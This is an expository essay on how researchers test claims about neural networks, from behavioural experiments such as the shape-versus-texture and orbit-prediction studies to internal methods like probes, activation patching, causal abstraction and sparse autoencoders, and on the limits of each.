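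*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) applies Mayo's standard to the claim that neural networks see as humans do. The case for this claim rests largely on prediction, as *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues) explains. Networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model of vision, and they are the best at predicting which mistakes people will make. But a network with millions of adjustable parameters might do this in ways that have little to do with human vision. If a network that works differently from human vision would also pass a test of prediction, that test is not a severe test of the claim.

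Mayo describes an experiment that comes closer. Researchers train people and networks to sort objects into categories that depend on how each object's parts are arranged, such as which part is above which. Both do well on new objects. When the researchers then swap the positions of an object's parts, people put it in a different category, but the network does not. The network had apparently learned to recognise the parts and not their arrangement. The earlier objects could not reveal this because parts and arrangement had always gone together.

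Bowers and colleagues blame the shortage of such experiments partly on peer review, because reviewers and editors often prefer models that resemble humans over evidence that models differ from them. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, argue that Bowers and colleagues would discard networks with some competence at recognising objects in favour of toy models that satisfy a checklist. Their objection is about which models are worth developing, so it doesn't make accurate classification better evidence that a network sees as people do.

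### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape, as people do. Many researchers believed they did. Ordinary photographs could not settle this, because a cat in a photograph has both the shape and the fur of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues used a program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, producing 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They asked people and four networks to assign each image to one of 16 categories, and told the people that there was no right answer.

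Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. The images were a severe test of the hypothesis that these networks classify images by shape as people do, because a network that did so would mostly have answered "cat" when given the image of the cat with elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that the networks rely on texture, but the experiment was a weaker test of that. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the supposed textures also contained colours and fragments of outlines. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), experimenters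 replaced the background with white, and ResNet-50 chose the texture increasingly often as they gradually restored it. The comparison with people was also flawed, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture with a filter, and 83% when they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares, which breaks up the object's overall shape. But with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of the object's parts, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

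This conclusion is also open to question. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a filter nearly identical to the one used in the experiment left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while shuffling the 36 small squares left only about 18% of the shape. The network may have performed better on the filtered photographs than on the shuffled ones partly because about half the texture remained. The shuffled photographs also look unlike anything in the training data, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Finally, the two groups define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a patch filled with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape.

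Both experiments nevertheless count against the claim that the standard ResNet-50 classifies images as people do. They support conflicting conclusions about how it does classify them. How the model classifies images is harder to establish, because an experimenter has to rule out every plausible alternative.

The results also apply only to the particular trained networks that were tested. After Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images whose textures had been replaced with the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. Wichmann et al. (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, reply to Bowers and colleagues that some newer networks favour shape about as much as humans do. A severe test of a 2015 design is therefore no evidence about a later design until someone repeats the test on the later one.

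### A model that predicted orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a different kind of experiment, in which they observed how a model learns a new task. Developers train a foundation model on a large body of data and then adapt it to many tasks. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a foundation model trained to predict sequences learns the structure behind them. Their main example comes from astronomy. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that orbits are ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by forces, and his laws also applied to problems other than orbits.

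Vafa and colleagues simulated millions of solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. The model could have made such accurate predictions with a method like Kepler's, a method like Newton's or some other method.

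The adaptation test relies on extrapolation, which any system has to do when it learns from a few examples. A system's inductive bias is the kinds of function it tends to learn when it extrapolates. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. If the transformer had learned to use this state, it should use it again when it learns a related task from limited data.

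Vafa and colleagues created 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set and compared the copies' predictions for new inputs. The copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law,

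F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. In five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. Vafa and colleagues also gave the true states to a simple method that predicts from the most similar known cases, and from its predictions the program recovered Newton's law every time. This control rules out the possibility that the task was too hard for any learner.

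They found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. A transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but when the model adapted to new tasks, it tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. The set of legal moves is enough to predict a legal move, so the original training did not require the model to distinguish the boards.

### What the orbit experiment implies about the inside of the model

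The experiment is good evidence that this transformer, fine-tuned in these ways, does not extrapolate by Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues write only that such models "behave as if they develop task-specific heuristics". They chose not to examine the model's internals, partly because those are hard to understand and may not reveal how it will behave on new data. The results do not establish that the weights encode five wrong laws of gravity. The search program returns the best formula it finds, so five different formulas may just mean that no simple formula describes the predictions.

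The results also do not establish that the original model lacked information about distance or force, because fine-tuning could have erased it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning on data where one mass never varied erased a model's internal encoding of speed and distance but preserved its encoding of mass. A probe that left the original model unchanged recovered a rough version of the inverse-square law. This objection is most relevant to a test in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on our solar system, where the sun's mass is always the same. It is less clear that the objection applies to the five formulas, which came from a model fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different masses.

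*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes Vafa and colleagues' finding as a failure of forces to appear in the model's internal representations, although Vafa and colleagues had not measured these. Liu and colleagues did examine the trained model's weights. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to estimate the true coordinates from the model's representations of the bins, the R² was only 0.86. They argue that a model with such a poor map could not calculate distances well enough to find the force. This conclusion may be premature, since the model's accurate predictions require usable information about positions in some form, and Liu and colleagues accept that it could have a better, nonlinear map.

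They then trained smaller transformers on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. When a model could use 100 positions, probes recovered the geometry of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the geometry. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian models made more accurate predictions, so anyone who chose among them by accuracy would have rejected the models that best represented force.

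These findings do not contradict the original experiment. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that his team was asking whether models had so far made the leap from prediction to understanding, not whether they could. The behavioural results are evidence about how his model adapts, whatever explains them. To explain them, Liu and colleagues had to examine internal representations, though a model may not use everything a probe can find in it.

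### Laws of behaviour

Kepler's laws were a scientific achievement before anyone could explain them. They describe planetary motion precisely, support predictions about planets not yet observed, and gave Newton something to explain. If knowing these laws counts as knowledge of the planets, then knowing a well-tested regularity in a model's behaviour should count as knowledge of the model.

Scaling laws are the clearest candidates. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the error of a language model falls smoothly as developers make the model larger, provided that they also have enough data and computing power. The error here is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Its relation to the number of parameters N was approximately

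L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduces the loss by about 5%. The law lets developers estimate the loss of a model that they have not yet built, without implying anything about what the individual parameters do. Like other empirical laws, it is open to correction. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with more computing power should increase the training data about as fast as the number of parameters, whereas Kaplan's results had favoured spending most of it on larger models.

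Researchers in machine psychology look for regularities in how a single language model behaves in different situations by giving it the kinds of experiment that psychologists give people. They have to be careful about drawing the same conclusions from the same results. When a person can repeat only about seven digits, psychologists infer a limit on short-term memory, but they already have other reasons to believe that people have such a memory. A language model may get the same score for a different reason, such as recognising the test.

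In a comment on Error Statistics, Bowers gives the example of Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, and in a test of reaction speed it would produce a time of one millisecond, or any other time they asked for. A journal editor declined to publish their commentary, partly on the grounds that Centaur's developers had never presented it as a theory. The finding still shows that Centaur's accurate predictions did not depend on human memory limits, and Bowers and colleagues did not need access to its weights to discover this.

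Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues more generally that researchers can learn from approximate descriptions. A post-hoc explanation is a simplified account of a model produced after training, such as a ranking of the inputs that most affected an output. Critics object that such an account is never entirely faithful to the model. Oh answers that scientists often learn from simplifications that are not strictly true. He asks researchers to state the limits within which an explanation holds, which he calls bounded factivity, and to test the hypotheses it suggests against the world.

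His main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes and used explanation methods to find which parts of the tissue mattered to the predictions. Insulin comes from beta cells, but the best network focused on other cells and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

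The example is better evidence that we can learn about diabetes this way than that we can learn about networks. The distance between two kinds of cell is the same whether or not the explanation was faithful, much as the theorem about knots did not depend on the network that suggested it. Some of the explanations also used the network's attention, which is internal, so the study was not strictly black-box. Oh distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding a model, and accepts that explanations of a model's behaviour may have to meet a stricter standard of truth. He also excludes generative models from his argument.

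His idea of stated limits is still useful for claims about models. The claim that smoothing the border lowers the classifier's score may be false of some moles. Researchers can test a more limited claim, that smoothing the border lowers the score in about nine out of ten clinic photographs of moles on white skin, and believe it if it passes.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, all written in advance by programmers. Whenever a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as an intelligent person's, so no questions asked within the hour would distinguish it from one. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because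 the programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

The machine could not exist, because even if each of 100 lines had only ten sensible continuations, the programmers would need 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that this doesn't matter. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

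The size of a lookup table matters much more to a scientist investigating an actual network. For addition on a clock face with 59 numbers, a table needs only 3,481 entries, so a network that gets every sum right could be using one. For the orbit model, 7,000 bins for each of two coordinates give 49 million possible positions for a planet and about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs of successive positions. Even if only one pair in a million ever occurred, a table of them would need more than 20 entries for every parameter in the model. The model's accuracy on new solar systems therefore can't come from looking up stored pairs, and it must use some more compact method.

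This inference combines behaviour with a fact about the model's size, and it rules out a class of mechanisms without anyone examining the weights. It does not identify the method, because Kepler's and Newton's methods are both compact. Block's argument shows that behaviour alone does not always determine the process, but behavioural evidence can still narrow the possibilities when researchers know something about the machine.

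### The claims that black-box work can support

Validation can support claims that a model is reliable. Experiments on inputs and outputs can also support claims about what a model's outputs depend on, such as the claim that the melanoma classifier's score depends on the border of the mole. A severe test can justify researchers in believing this whether or not the classifier is reliable, even if it is wrong about most moles.

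Such a claim also limits what the mechanism could be. If changing only the border changes the score, information about the border must reach the output somehow. The results rule out any hypothesis that the network ignores borders, and any other that predicts the wrong response to the edited photographs. Black-box experiments therefore provide knowledge about mechanisms, mostly by elimination. They can identify the right mechanism only if researchers have other grounds for a short list of candidates and those candidates would behave differently on inputs that researchers can test.

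Claims about particular internal states are much harder to justify with experiments on inputs and outputs. The doctor's edited photographs might justify her belief that the classifier responds to ragged borders, but not a belief that certain neurons in a middle layer detect them. A network that combined information from hundreds of neurons, or detected borders in two separate places, could give each photograph she tried the same score as a network that relied on those particular neurons.

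## What probes and interventions show about a model's internals

The doctor tests the melanoma classifier by editing photographs, but only its developers can record the activation of every neuron while it processes a photograph, or change some of those activations partway through and see what happens to the score. Recordings show what information the activations carry, but the developers usually have to change something to find out whether the classifier uses that information.

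### Linear probes

The simplest probes are linear. For a property that is either present or absent, such as a ragged border, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b),

where the h's are the activations in one layer, the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns in training, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and training has produced w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = −1. If a photograph gives activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p ≈ 0.82 and the probe classifies the border as ragged. Activations of 0.2 and 0.6 give a sum of −1.2, so p ≈ 0.23 and the probe classifies the border as smooth. The developers train the probe on photographs whose borders dermatologists have labelled, and test it on others.

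If the probe classifies 95% of new photographs correctly, the layer must contain information that distinguishes ragged borders from smooth ones. But the pixels contain that information too, since a dermatologist can see the border in the photograph. A complex enough probe could learn to detect borders from the pixels alone, so the probe's accuracy might come from its own training rather than from anything the classifier has computed.

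### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much of the work a probe does itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels such as "noun" and "verb". They then made up a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random. If "dog" happened to get "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

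| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it could memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise labels.

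*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the method's control task, which uses random labels, is too unlike the real task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but its random label never changes, so the best strategy on the control task is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Measured by this gap, it was the least selective probe in the paper, although another of the paper's tests had indicated the opposite.

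Even a perfect control would show only whether the information comes from the model or the probe. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the model's activations encode the property. But they could encode it without that information affecting the output. For example, a middle layer of the melanoma classifier might carry accurate information about hairs on the skin simply because earlier layers pass on most of what is in the photograph, even though later layers don't use it.

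### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the rest of the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property by indicating that the property is present when it is not.

The condition about misrepresentation is included because a representation is the sort of thing that can be wrong. Suppose a shadow falls across a smooth mole, the activations that normally accompany ragged borders appear, and the later layers raise the score as they would for a ragged mole. It is natural to say that the classifier has misrepresented the border as ragged. If the later layers did not use those activations, the activations would not misrepresent the border.

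A probe can provide evidence that a model's activations contain information, such as whether a mole is smooth or ragged. To get evidence that the model uses that information and can misrepresent the mole, developers have to intervene. They replace the activations for a smooth mole with those for a ragged one and check whether the classifier responds as it would to a ragged mole.

### Othello-GPT

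In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a transformer that they had trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns to place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already there. The transformer, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board, and learned to predict a legal next move. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it kept track of the board or had only memorised patterns in the lists.

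Li and colleagues first trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong less than 2% of the time, but about a quarter of the time on a transformer with random weights. Like a control task, this comparison tested whether the probes could work out the board by themselves, and it showed that they could not.

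They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour changed, and let the transformer continue. It mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that cannot arise in a real game, which the transformer could not have memorised. The predictions were right for the board now encoded in the activations but wrong for the game in progress, so the experiment provides evidence for all three of Harding's conditions.

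Linear probes failed when they were trained to classify discs as black or white, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that they work very well when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A negative result from a probe may therefore mean only that researchers have defined the property differently from how the network represents it.

A network can use the state of an Othello board to predict moves and still not extrapolate from it after fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers adapting to new Othello tasks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' evidence, which is about how their transformer performed its original task.

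### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more general kind of intervention that doesn't require a probe. Researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. With the melanoma classifier, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a photograph of a mole with a ragged border, and record the activations and the score.
2. Run it on a copy in which an editor has smoothed the border, and record the score.
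3. Run it on the smoothed copy again, but replace the activations of a chosen group of neurons with those from step 1, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the lost score comes back.

The normalised effect of the patch is

E = (S_patched − S_smooth) / (S_ragged − S_smooth),

where each S is the score from the corresponding run. It equals 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the whole difference. Suppose the score is 4.0 for the ragged mole and 1.0 for the smoothed one. If patching group A raises the score to 3.4, then E = 2.4/3 = 0.8. If patching group B raises it to 1.3, then E = 0.1.

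An effect of 0.8 justifies the claim that group A's activations are enough to restore most of the difference that smoothing made to this photograph. It doesn't follow that group A detects ragged borders, because smoothing may also have blurred the edge of the mole, as in the doctor's experiment.

An effect of 1 from patching group A also doesn't show that the classifier needs group A. Suppose groups A and C both carry the information, and either alone is enough for a high score. Patching either group into the smoothed run will then have an effect of 1. But if developers do the reverse and copy the smoothed activations of only one group into the ragged run, the score will not fall, because the other group is enough to keep it high. Someone who tried only the reverse experiment would wrongly conclude that neither group mattered.

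Researchers can also combine patching with control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a given internal state will succeed in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might score well just by detecting a state's position. To test this, the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by a mean AUC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they were detecting something besides position.

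### Circuits

A circuit is a set of neurons or other components in a network, together with the connections between them, that carries out a task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used a form of patching to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some of the heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce the attention that the model pays to "John", and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled the copying heads, some other heads partly took over the copying.

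One way to test a circuit is to remove the rest of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines circuit error as the share of inputs for which the circuit alone gives a different output from the whole network. A low error justifies the claim that the circuit is sufficient to produce the network's outputs on the tested inputs. A claim about what each part of the circuit contributes requires further experiments on those parts. The backup heads in GPT-2 also show that a circuit can be sufficient without being the only sufficient one.

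### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. Causal abstraction is a formal account of implementation. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the states and intervening on the corresponding variables have matching effects.

In one standard task, a network receives four objects and should answer yes if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm first computes two variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then compares them. Suppose researchers think that certain activations record the first variable. They run the network on A, A, B, C, where only the first pair matches and the answer is no. They then replace those activations with the ones from a run on D, E, F, F, where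 the first pair doesn't match. If they are right and the network uses this algorithm, both variables are now false, so the answer should change to yes.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct. High accuracy supports the hypothesis over any algorithm that predicts different answers after the same swaps, even if the two algorithms always give the same answers without intervention.

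A network may spread a variable over many neurons instead of storing it in a few. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of a layer as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

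f = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Vf + c,

where f gives the strength of each feature, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and W, V, b and c are learned. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),

so it penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the use of too many features. The constant λ determines how these count against each other. Researchers then look at the texts or images that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

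Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can find properties that nobody thought to look for. But the word "feature" can be confusing, because people use it both for something inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). A good reconstruction justifies a claim about how the activations vary. The label given to a feature is a further hypothesis, and so is the claim that the network uses the feature.

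In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the usual automated method of scoring how well labels describe features gave results similar to those for trained models. The labels can therefore mislead people about what a model has learned. Text has a great deal of structure of its own, which an autoencoder can pick up from activations that merely carry it. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with a random baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

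Attribution graphs use features to explain a single output. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with dictionary features and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

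A graph describes a computation in the substitute model, which may differ from the original, so by itself it justifies only a hypothesis about the original. The Sacramento experiment tested that hypothesis on the original model. Heap and colleagues' finding does not undermine the experiment, because features that merely reflect the structure of text probably would not redirect the answer in this way. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

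### Unspoken words in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read and changed the internal states of larger Claude models with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word, it finds a direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either at once or later in the text. (Strictly, the lens works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) They calculated

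J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

over 1,000 prompts. This is a table of how much each activation in the final layer changes, on average, when an activation in the earlier layer changes slightly. Multiplying the earlier activations by J and converting the result into scores in the model's usual way gives a ranked list of words.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else. For example, activations with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would then have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

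Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might have contained a trace of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer without any reasoning about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly. The concept swaps took effect earlier than the answer swaps, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has.

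Another experiment tested whether a model uses the same representation of a language in different tasks. The model read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A probe would have found the language in both cases, but it could not have shown that only the author question depended on that form of the information.

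The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model wrote text in lines of fixed width, the lens showed no numbers, yet the model broke its lines at about the right place. The model must have tracked length in some form that the lens does not detect.

Gurnee and colleagues then built ordinary probes for the unspoken concepts and split each probe's direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions fixed. Most of what these probes detected had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

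The swaps often failed. In a test that applied one swap to many questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, 76 of 192 attempts gave the predicted answer. Doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. Swaps failed most often when the lens had barely detected the original concept. The model may sometimes reach its answer in another way, or the lens may have the wrong direction for some concepts, especially those without a single-word name. The paper also compares these representations with a theory of consciousness, but the evidence about spiders and Spanish doesn't depend on that comparison.

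### One network, many circuits

The experiments on Claude tested one hypothesis about each answer but did not rule out every other hypothesis that would predict the same results. To find out how many such hypotheses there can be, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list all the candidates.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, such as "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A and not B, or B and not A". They found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to assign logical operations to the neurons that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536 for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.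 When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further.

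These counts depend partly on what the tests require. A network with two redundant routes to the answer contains two sufficient circuits, so there is no conflict unless someone claims that it has only one. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so an interpretation of a neuron has very few values to explain, apart from some random noise that the experimenters added. Responses to thousands of photographs would constrain a neuron's interpretation much more. But assigning "and" and "or" to the same neuron is a real conflict, and the tests did not settle it.

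Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but ask anyone who thinks so to show why. As a first step, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out and testing it against several criteria at once.

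They also consider a pragmatic reply, that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. Other researchers had already used a version of this reply to defend alignment maps against the objection that swaps activate normally inactive pathways. The reply may reasonably satisfy an engineer, but it won't satisfy a critic who wants to know which mechanism the network actually uses. An explanation can be useful for control without identifying that mechanism.

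### Alignment maps that do the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem with causal abstraction. The definition doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The number of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for digital images and finite texts. Different inputs must produce different activations in each layer, and for any given output, each layer must have some setting that can produce it. The network must perform the task and have enough neurons, arranged in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

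Informally, the argument is that if every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations and returns the value the algorithm's variable would have had. After a swap, it selects activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but the match comes from the map.

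Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using Pythia language models and sentences like the one about Mary and John. With non-linear maps, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot complete the sentences correctly. With linear maps, the accuracy came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and rose during training roughly as the model's performance did.

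They point out that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Such a map might be impossible to learn from limited data or might fail on new inputs. But the maps in their experiments succeeded on examples held out from training, so testing on held-out examples of the same kind is not enough to solve the problem.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, since it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable in a non-linear form. But it also notes that researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small networks that repeat sequences of symbols, so a researcher who considers only linear maps may miss real representations.

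Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can link properties that have no causal relation in the network, making those properties imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations are less likely to do this, but they fail on tasks that require a more flexible map.

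*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that an exact match under interventions does not establish where each variable is in the network. To establish that, researchers must also assign separate parts of the network to separate variables and show that intervening on each part changes only that part's variable.

How researchers found the map also affects how much a successful swap shows. Sutter and colleagues trained theirs to make the swaps succeed, so success on similar swaps was not a severe test of the algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their directions from ordinary text, without training them to turn a question about spiders into one about ants. The change in the answer from 8 to 6 therefore confirmed a prediction that could easily have failed.

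### Is mechanistic explanation worth pursuing?

Philosophers and researchers disagree about how much to expect from this work. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by learning what the parts do and how they work together. They argue that this knowledge would help people predict failures in new situations, since nobody can test a network on every input.

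Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability testing could not have predicted this. When researchers looked inside the model, they found neurons that respond to both pictures of an object and its written name, which explains the mistake. A tester could have found the mistake without examining the neurons, by happening to try a labelled apple. But someone who knows about the neurons has a reason to try labels, and to expect the same mistake with other objects.

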